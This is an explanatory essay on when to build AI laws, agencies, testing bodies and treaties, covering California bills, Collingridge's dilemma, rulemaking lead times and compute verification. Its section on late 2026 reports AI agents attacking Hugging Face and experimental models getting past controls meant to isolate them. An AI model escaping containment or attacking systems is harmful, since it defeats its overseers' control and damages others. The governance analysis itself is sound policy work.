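# Timing AI Governance Relative to the Arrival of AI Capabilities

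## What the timing question is and why it is hard

The timing question is when governments should create laws, public bodies and agreements to control artificial intelligence (AI), relative to when AI systems gain the capabilities those measures are meant to address. Rules written before a danger exists rest partly on guesses, but if a government waits until the danger is plain, some of the harm will already have happened. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued in *When to Regulate AI* (2023) that the underlying question for emerging technologies is "not whether to regulate, but when".

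### Two California bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. These requirements applied to models that cost $100 million or more, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to oversee the most capable systems. No AI system had yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the bill described, and its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, wanted to act before one did. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he said, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

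Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and objected to a threshold based only on a model's cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public would meanwhile have a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted a law informed by evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, which is reasonable but leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

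California's Senate Bill 243, which regulates companion chatbots (programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner), followed the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots. One was Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it and testified for the bill. In August 2025 the bill's author, State Senator Steve Padilla, wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to. The bill passed by 33 votes to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must remind minors that they are talking to a machine, keep sexual content away from them, follow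 a protocol when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and report every year on what they find. Families can sue operators who do not comply.

With hindsight, SB 243's drafters could identify a specific failure, a chatbot with nothing useful to offer a suicidal child, and write a duty to address it. There was still disagreement about how strict the law should be. Two advocacy groups preferred a rival bill that would have required companies to show first that their chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child (CalMatters, 2025).

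Two bills are too few to show that laws pass once there are victims, and these two differed in much besides timing, including whom they would have burdened. Newsom also signed a second Wiener bill on large AI developers, SB 53, a year after the veto, with no catastrophe in between. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists it among the new laws.

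### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

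His example, which the philosopher Marvin Croy retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. The effects are now easy to list but very hard to undo. Chesterman describes one attempt to look ahead, a British Royal Commission of 1906 that studied the risks of motor vehicles and concluded that dust was the chief one.

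Controlling a technology late is hard because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies adapt to it, so changing it means changing them too. People also adapt and acquire an interest in keeping things as they are.

Collingridge had little hope for better forecasting. He thought people deciding about a young technology act under ignorance, meaning they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone put probabilities on them. So he focused on control instead and advised choosing options that are easy to correct, where a mistake comes to light quickly and cheaply, does little damage while it lasts, and costs little to put right. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that readers often overlook his other recommendations, which were to keep several technical options open, manage entrenchment as it develops, and make experts less dogmatic.

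Croy raises a good objection to the remedy of keeping mistakes correctable. Monitoring and spare options cost money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on them. That requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the foresight Collingridge said nobody has. In 1908 no one could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy concludes that prediction is a matter of degree and that our knowledge of most technologies falls somewhere between ignorance and hindsight. If he is right, forecasts of AI capability are worth having even when they are poor.

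With AI, lawmakers may be able to correct a rule but not withdraw the technology. A legislature can repeal a misguided testing requirement in its next session, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Making rules easy to correct is therefore a good way to deal with bad rules, but it only partly protects against bad outcomes.

The dilemma is less binding in practice than it sounds, judging by some forty years of environmental, health and safety regulation that Edward Parson reviewed in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Regulators coped well when a new technology did harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of engine produced exhaust. They also coped with nuclear power and civil aviation, even though nobody could calculate those risks exactly, because there were few operators, they were competent, and almost no one opposed strict safety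 rules. Control came more slowly, and with more conflict, where the mechanism of harm was new, as when chemists found that refrigerant gases destroy ozone. It was also difficult where the harm depended on how people adopted a technology, or where one name covered a loose collection of capabilities.

Parson classes AI as a loose bundle and warns that rules for such bundles tend to cover too much or too little, or are easy to evade. Newsom made much the same complaint about SB 1047's threshold. But the classification is probably too pessimistic for some AI harms. Breaking into computers is an old offence, so a government that wants to prevent AI systems from doing it starts with far more knowledge than one worried about how chatbots affect adolescence.

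### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is a related idea that people often conflate with Collingridge's. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". As a result, some activities fall under rules written for older machines and others under none. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) attributes the problem partly to users, who adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones, and partly to governments, which have become worse at adapting.

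The two problems need different solutions. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have solved the pacing problem but still would not know what to write. Even a danger that parliament foresaw perfectly could arrive before the response was ready, because of lead time, which is the time from the decision to build a rule, agency or agreement until it works in practice. For AI, Marchant suggests "soft law", meaning codes, standards and guidelines that nobody can enforce in court but that institutions can adopt and revise quickly. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he calls it far from perfect and defends it mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse.

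### Four kinds of intervention

"Regulating AI" covers at least four different things a government might build.

- Binding rules oblige developers or users of AI to do something or refrain from it, with a penalty for breach. SB 243 is one.
- Agencies are public bodies with the staff, budget and legal mandate to supervise an industry. The Board of Frontier Models would have been one.
- Testing capacity is the people, computers, methods and access with which a government can find out for itself what an AI system is able to do. In his veto message Newsom pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was then developing guidance on national security risks.
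- International agreements are commitments between states, together with verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which shares the benefits of nuclear technology with states that promise not to build weapons.

There is no reason to expect one right moment for all four. Building testing capacity early seems the easiest to defend. It forbids nothing, so starting too soon wastes little besides money and staff time, and testing produces knowledge without which early rules are risky. Binding rules are the most exposed to Collingridge's dilemma, because they have to specify who must do what. An agency falls in between, because a legislature can found one before it knows which rules it will need, but an agency with nothing definite to do may struggle to keep good people or justify its budget.

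International agreements are hard to time. They need the consent of governments that distrust one another, which is a reason to start long before the need is urgent, but those governments may not consent until something has frightened them. The IAEA's founders negotiated while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still fresh. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay for Just Security written before the events of 2026, Chesterman calls the lack of any comparable shock from AI perhaps the greatest flaw in the analogy between AI and nuclear energy. He also notes that nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, whereas "AI" is an amorphous term.

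The four also depend on one another. A law requiring developers to test their models achieves little if nobody in government can judge the results, so a country might sensibly fund testing years before it prohibits anything.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Capability arrival is the date when AI systems can first do the specific thing that a rule targets. Nobody knows this date in advance, so it is best stated as a range of dates with probabilities. Acting too early means committing to a measure before anyone knows enough to design it well, when waiting would have produced a better one in time. Acting too late means the measure starts to work only after the harm has occurred, or after so many people depend on the technology that it has become very hard to control. Timing is judged by when a measure starts to work, so a law signed one year before capability arrival is two years late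 if it takes three years to work.

Acting too early has these costs:

- The rule may guard against the wrong thing. Authorities in the first days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers, as Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026).
- Research and business may go elsewhere. After the United States limited stem-cell research in 2001, Chesterman writes, its researchers in the field fell behind those abroad.
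- The public, and perhaps the government too, may believe that someone has dealt with the problem.
- The mistake may stay on the books, because agreement on a law is hard to reach and few legislators want to reopen it.
- A clumsy or failed attempt can organise opponents and make the next attempt harder.

Acting too late has others:

- People get hurt whom an earlier rule would have protected.
- Control costs more, for the reasons Collingridge gave.
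- Some harm is permanent. Parson counts it as success when regulation lags behind a technology and then catches up, but only where the damage is not sudden or irreversible.
- Governments have to build institutions in a hurry, after the first emergency and before the next.
- Until they do, prosecutors and courts must manage with general laws that nobody wrote with AI in mind.

These harms fall unevenly. A small country that regulates strictly may lose companies without making the world's AI any safer, which is one reason most states, in Chesterman's account, fear overregulation more than underregulation. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reply that not acting is also a decision that shapes what follows. They also reject the idea that governments get only one chance to regulate, since legislatures can in principle amend the laws they pass. But they concede that institutions prefer stability to revision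 and that rules tend to outlast the reasons for them.

Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell which error a government made, or whether it made one. In the 1970s, biologists paused some early gene-splicing experiments, assessed the danger, tightened laboratory safety and resumed the experiments, and nothing terrible happened. Parson points out that either good management or luck could explain this outcome.

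### Where AI and the law stand in December 2026

Some of what sounded speculative when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 has since happened. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has acknowledged that its experimental models got past the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Johnson reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). It is suing under its general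 unfair business practices law, which carries penalties of $2,500 per violation, and under public nuisance law. The European Union has a broad AI Act but moved to revise it before it was fully in force. President Trump has issued an executive order that seeks to override state AI laws, and Congress is still arguing over what should replace them. A bipartisan House proposal would suspend them for three years, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

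## How long national rules, agencies and testing bodies take to build

A national rule goes through several stages before it changes what an AI developer does, and passing the law is often one of the quicker ones. The best measurements come from the United States, where auditors have timed federal rulemaking. None of the rules they timed concerned AI, so the figures are only an indirect guide.

### The stages

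- Drafting and passing a law can take months or years. California's chatbot law, SB 243, went from introduction to signature in under nine months. The European Union's AI Act took about three years, and the US drug law of 1938 took five.
- Rulemaking is the process by which an agency turns a law's general commands into detailed obligations. American averages run from about one year to nearly eight, depending on the agency.
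- Technical standards specify how to build or measure something, for instance how to test a model for a particular hazard. International ones usually take about three years.
- Hiring one ordinary US federal employee takes roughly 100 days. AI specialists are harder to get, because industry pays them far more.
- Enforcement can start once the rule is in effect, typically a month or two after publication, unless a court suspends it.

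Some of these stages can overlap. A government can hire people and start on standards while the legislature is still debating. Steps within rulemaking can overlap too. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) meets employers and workers' groups while its staff and contractors study whether a proposed standard is feasible. Other stages must happen in order. An agency needs a law that authorises its rule, and it normally has to publish a proposal and consider the comments before it can finish the rule.

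Suppose that passing a law takes one year, rulemaking four, developing standards three, and the wait for the rule to take effect six months. Done one after another, these steps take eight and a half years. If the standards are developed during rulemaking, the total falls to five and a half years, and finishing them sooner would not shorten it further.

### How long rulemaking takes

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) timed 16 rules that four federal bodies issued between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from initiation to final publication. The quickest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on online shareholder forums, took eight months, and the slowest, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on drug labelling for physicians, took nearly 14 years. SEC rules averaged just over one year, transport rules just over three, environmental rules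 five and a half, and FDA rules seven.

GAO warns that its sample does not represent all federal rules. With only four rules per body, one slow case can change the average a lot. Without the labelling rule, the FDA's average falls from seven years to under five.

On average, the agencies took a little over two and a half years to publish a proposal and a little over a year and a half more to issue a final rule. These averages leave out some of the work, because staff had often studied an issue for years before the official start. Two of the drinking-water rules relied on the work of an expert panel that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had convened years before it proposed them.

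One rule in the sample, the Department of Transportation's requirements for human space flight, dealt with a young technology and took just under two years. Officials told GAO that rules on new issues typically take longer. One case doesn't refute that, but it suggests that novelty does not always slow a rule down.

Workplace safety standards take much longer. GAO's 2012 study found that all 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Courts require OSHA to show that a standard is technologically and economically feasible in each industry it affects. To do this, staff must visit worksites, generally with the employer's permission. Designing an industry survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. Experts and officials also blamed procedural requirements added since 1980 and shifting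 priorities.

Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took four years and seven months on average, about half as long as the rest. Some of the time was saved by skipping steps, since Congress had exempted at least three of the nine from requirements such as public comment.

The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a lower figure, a median of 13 months across federal rules, including a few that agencies issued almost instantly. It argues that excessive delay is a problem of particular agencies. The median rule from the agency that runs the Medicare health programme took just over a year. But Cato and GAO agree that OSHA is slow. Cato found only four OSHA rules in the period it studied, and they took a decade on average.

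The advocacy group Public Citizen found that rules with large economic effects took an average of about two and a half years to complete, counting from their first appearance on the government's published agenda. When the agency had also issued an advance notice asking for views before it drafted the rule, the average was 4.4 years, twice as long as without one, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. Agencies may use advance notices for rules that were going to be difficult anyway, as Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out, so the difference doesn't show that early consultation adds two years.

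These averages cover only rules that agencies finished. When GAO reported in 2012, OSHA had been working on a standard for silica dust since 1997 and one for beryllium since 2000, and had completed neither. Elections add further delay. After every change of party at the White House from 1981 to GAO's 2009 study, the new administration recommended that agencies postpone rules from the end of the previous one.

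The timeline for an AI rule aimed at a handful of large developers would probably be closer to that of a transport rule than a workplace rule, because the agency would not have to study every industry in the country. Three years seems a reasonable planning figure, but there is a real chance the rule would take six if the companies fight it. A legislature can avoid agency rulemaking by writing the duties into the statute, as California did with SB 243, but then legislators have to get the technical details right themselves.

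### Two older regulators

An agency can go decades after its founding without real power. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made the US Department of Agriculture's chemistry bureau responsible for catching adulterated and mislabelled medicines, but only once they were on sale. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover false claims that a medicine cured a disease. Congress extended the act to such claims a year later, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud.

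The bureau's successor, the FDA, backed a replacement bill that reached Congress in 1933 and stalled. In 1937 a company sold sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work tracking down the bottles. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the agency relied on a labelling offence. The company had called its product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, but it contained none.

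The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, passed 32 years after the first law, required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. Until 1962, a drug could still go on sale by default if the FDA did not object in time. The weak early agency was still worth having, because the death toll would probably have been higher without its inspectors.

Aviation regulation took much less time to set up. The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots and certify aircraft. The department's first regulations took effect at the end of that year, and by April 1927 it had issued its first pilot's licence and its first certificate for an aircraft design. The industry wanted federal regulation because passengers' fear of flying hurt business, and engineers already knew a lot about why aircraft crashed. Making the regulator independent took longer.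 Congress created a separate civil aviation authority in 1938 and the Federal Aviation Agency, the direct predecessor of today's regulator, only in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon.

A licensing regime can start within a year if the industry cooperates and the regulator knows what to check. Some AI companies ask for regulation, but there is not yet an agreed list of checks that would show that a frontier model is safe.

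### The British and American testing institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million in initial funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and published its first results from testing models in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. The US Department of Commerce announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and named a director in February 2024. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to models before release. That November the two institutes published the results of a joint test they had run on an Anthropic model before its release.

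Neither the American nor the British institute had any legal power to demand a model. Leading American companies agreed voluntarily to share details, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British institute is still a research organisation inside a government department, according to the page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

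The two have fared very differently since. Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then it was well on the way to having more than 100 technical staff. It has also moved closer to the centre of government. In September 2026 Jade Leung became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China on increasingly powerful agents, but considers its position delicate as calls for regulation grow.

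In the United States, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It more recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a White House campaign to replace the term "AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Fall, resigned after three months and that the head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to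 a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

ABC News puts the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In June 2026, after the centre had operated for more than two years without its own law, a House committee voted unanimously to give it a basis in statute, with $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

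Good tests take time even for a body that already exists. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the American centre announced a partnership with the company Scale AI in February 2025, and that the partnership released its first product in October 2026, a set of 600 chemistry questions for judging how much a model could help a novice do harm. Those 20 months are an upper limit on the work, since the partners first had to agree on a subject. But a government can't simply use a public test instead, because models learn the widely distributed ones and their scores stop meaning much.

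### Why testing comes sooner than licensing

A minister can create a testing body inside an existing department without waiting for a new law. Because such a body doesn't prohibit anything, it can start with crude methods and replace them later.

A licensing regime needs a law that says who must apply and what they must show. The regulator then needs enough staff to decide every application on time. Applicants it turns down can go to court, so it also needs evidence strong enough to defend its decisions there. An existing testing body shortens the wait, but the law and the rulemaking will still take years.

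The next government can weaken a body without a statute as easily as an earlier one set it up, as the American centre's last two years suggest. A government can also give the work to another body. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. It asks developers to let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. Still, the order created a testing process without any new law, and developers take part voluntarily.

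### What emergencies speed up

US agencies can legally speed up rulemaking. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), they can skip publishing a proposed rule in some circumstances. OSHA can also issue an emergency temporary standard, but at the time of GAO's workplace study it had not done so since 1983, because it found the required evidence of danger too hard to assemble.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its first emergency standard for covid, covering health-care workplaces, in June 2021, more than a year into the pandemic. That November, eight weeks after an announcement by President Biden, it issued another, which required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested. The Supreme Court blocked the second standard in January 2022, ruling that Congress had probably not given OSHA authority over a risk that people face in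 everyday life as well as at work. OSHA withdrew the standard two weeks later.

In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell covid antibody tests without its authorisation, provided they had checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. This got tests to the public quickly, but many turned out to be unreliable, and in May the FDA began to require companies to submit their evidence. A government that rushed out safety tests for AI models could run into the same problem, and it might take longer to notice, because nobody would complain about a test that wrongly passed a dangerous model until something went wrong.

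OSHA's ordinary standards also show that a rule made quickly may not last. The fastest of the 58 that GAO studied, which updated the limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances, took 15 months, and a court later threw all of it out. Taking longer doesn't guarantee that a standard will last either, since Congress overturned an ergonomics standard that had taken more than eight years.

OSHA's founding law, passed in 1970, gave the agency an even quicker way to set rules. For two years, it could adopt existing standards, including voluntary industry ones, without public comment. This gave OSHA a full rulebook almost at once, but the law did not require the agency to keep those rules up to date. Four decades later, the vast majority had not changed since OSHA adopted them, despite big advances in machinery and equipment. AI methods can go out of date in months, so borrowing industry standards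 to get started would be sensible only with a firm date for revising them.

### Lead times compared

The periods below start and end at different points, so the third column matters as much as the second.

| Type of body or measure | Lead time | From what to what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI testing body | 12 to 13 months | Announcement to first published model tests | British and American institutes, 2023–24 |
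| New government test for a chemical hazard | Up to 20 months | Partnership to first benchmark | FedScoop |
| State law with the duties written in | 11 months | Introduction to taking effect | California's SB 243 |
| Federal financial rule | 8 months to 1.8 years; average just over 1 year | Initiation to final rule | GAO, 2009 |
| Federal transport rule | 1.9 to 5.1 years; average just over 3 | Initiation to final rule | GAO, 2009 |
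| Federal environmental rule | 4.2 to 6.4 years; average 5.5 | Initiation to final rule | GAO, 2009 |
| Federal food or drug rule | 11 months to 13.9 years; average 7 | Initiation to final rule | GAO, 2009 |
| Federal workplace safety standard | 15 months to 19 years; average 7.75 | Initiation to final rule | GAO, 2012 |
| Licensing with a willing industry (aviation) | Under 1 year | Law to first licences | Air Commerce Act, 1926 |
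| Safety review before sale (medicines) | 32 years | First drug law to the law requiring review | Acts of 1906 and 1938 |

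## How long treaties, international bodies and verification take to build

An international agreement on AI would depend on four processes, each with its own timeline. Negotiation runs from the first serious proposal until states have a text to sign. The agreement then enters into force only when enough of them have ratified the text, which means accepting it as binding. Someone must also recruit and train inspectors, and engineers may have to develop the technology for verification.

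Governments can start training inspectors and developing verification technology before there is a treaty. Seismologists began designing a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions in 1976, eighteen years before the talks that produced a comprehensive test ban. If governments wait for signatures before they start, the time it takes to build verification is added to the time it takes to negotiate.

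### Nuclear and chemical treaties

The starting dates below are partly a matter of judgement, since diplomats often discussed a subject for years before they negotiated in earnest.

| Agreement | Negotiation | Signature to entry into force | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Failed within months, 1946 | Never | None |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Almost 3 years, 1953–56 | 9 months | First inspection rules in 1961 |
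| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 7 years, 1961–68 | 20 months | Model inspection agreement in 1971 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 6 years, 1981–87 | 6 months | Inspections began a month later |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 years, 1980–92 | Over 4 years | Inspections began within about two months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Under 3 years, 1994–96 | Not in force after 30 years | Sensor network works anyway |
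| New START | 1 year, 2009–10 | 10 months | Inspections began two months later |

The United States proposed international control of nuclear energy in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. Under the plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations (UN), an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity from the uranium mine onward. No state could veto punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. In December a UN commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The plan asked the Soviet Union to stop before it caught up with the United States, which was an obstacle even though conditions seemed favourable, with only one country holding the weapon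 and everyone having seen what it could do. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

In December 1953, President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal for an agency that would spread the benefits of nuclear energy. That agency, the IAEA, was founded in July 1957. Its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, greatly expanded its job by requiring countries without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. Even then, inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite the inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system greatly. They agreed on a model for the stronger inspections in 1997, forty years after the agency's founding. Baker found no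 known major failure of the stronger system.

States agreed on intrusive inspections for chemical weapons before the treaty took effect, which helps explain why the talks took so long. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 but did not get the 65 ratifications it needed until late 1996. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission in The Hague trained inspectors for the future Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), so they could start almost as soon as the treaty entered into force in April 1997. Access to private companies took longer in at least one important country. The United States needed a further law and regulations, and international inspectors did not visit its commercial chemical plants until 2000.

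The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, eight of the 44 had still not ratified it when Baker wrote in 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The treaty's preparatory body built most of the sensor network anyway, and the network has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. A verification system can evidently be useful even if its treaty never takes effect.

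The United States and the Soviet Union got a quick deal on an earlier test ban, signed in the summer of 1963, by leaving out underground tests. Seismologists could not always tell these tests from earthquakes, so on-site inspections mattered, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

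Of the agreements in the table that led to on-site inspections, only New START took less than six years to get from the first talks to inspections. It took about two, because its negotiators could reuse the definitions, procedures and trained inspectors of an earlier treaty. Baker finds, more broadly, that every one of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspection of intermediate-range missiles before inspection of long-range ones. This is a good argument for starting a limited AI verification system early, even one that nobody would trust to verify a serious ban.

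### What the treaty data show about ratification and inspection

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms-control agreements. In April 2026 it gave about 60 researchers, students and practitioners two days to look for lessons for AI. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, one team, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, studied the ratification gap, meaning the states that sign a treaty but do not ratify it. Across 128 agreements, they found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether a treaty had two parties or many. Treaties with more verification had, if anything, a slightly smaller gap.

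The gap is concentrated in a few treaties. The database lists 33 states that signed but did not ratify the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales between countries, though newer UN figures put the number at 25. The team suspects that domestic politics explains most of the gap. Ratification in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the longer ratification takes, the more likely a new government will inherit the treaty. But the team based this explanation on individual cases and earlier literature and did not test it with the data.

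These results come from a very short project, and counting verification mechanisms is a crude way to measure how intrusive they are. The database also has a selection problem because it contains only agreements that states managed to conclude. A ban on underground tests that failed in 1963 over the number of inspections would therefore not count against strict verification. The findings give some reassurance that strict inspection will not delay ratification. They provide little evidence about whether it slows negotiation, and the chemical weapons talks suggest that it can.

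In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an international body's inspectors 47% of the time, and those bodies relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. An agreement between the United States and China alone could therefore use mutual inspection, which has been widely used, and would not have to wait for a new organisation. The team thinks a worldwide treaty would need a new organisation.

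Such an organisation would have trouble finding staff. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, by the team's figures, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Its procedures would also go out of date quickly. The 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### What checking an AI agreement would involve

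Daley's test case is a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold (a set number of computing operations) and let the other monitor it. Each would want to know that the other was not training a large model in secret, and checking that would take three steps.

1. **Locating the chips.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Inspectors could compare the makers' production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres. Chips could also report their own position: if a chip exchanges signals with several servers in known places, the delays show roughly where it is.
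2. **Inspecting the data centres.** Inspectors would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Satellite images and electricity use could help them find sites that nobody had declared.
3. **Confirming what the chips computed.** The operator would keep a log of the work. Inspectors would pick samples, run them again on hardware that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. Power use and network traffic offer a rougher check, because large training runs need chips to exchange a lot of data.

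The third step is the hardest, since the log might contain a company's most valuable secrets or a military's plans. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a way to protect this information. As the chips work, the system produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that can later be used to check the data but don't reveal them. The operator then sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected. Software there confirms that the data match the commitments, tests them against the agreed rules and reports only the result.

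If the agreement also limited what a model could do, inspectors would have to test the model itself and check that nobody had swapped in a weaker one, and the tests for this are still immature.

### How soon the technology could be ready

Harack and colleagues concluded in a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could "within a few years if serious efforts are made". The time depends on where the monitoring equipment goes. Separate devices attached to a data centre's network might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New security features inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have to replace much of their existing stock. But they expected verification of AI in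 weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious work.

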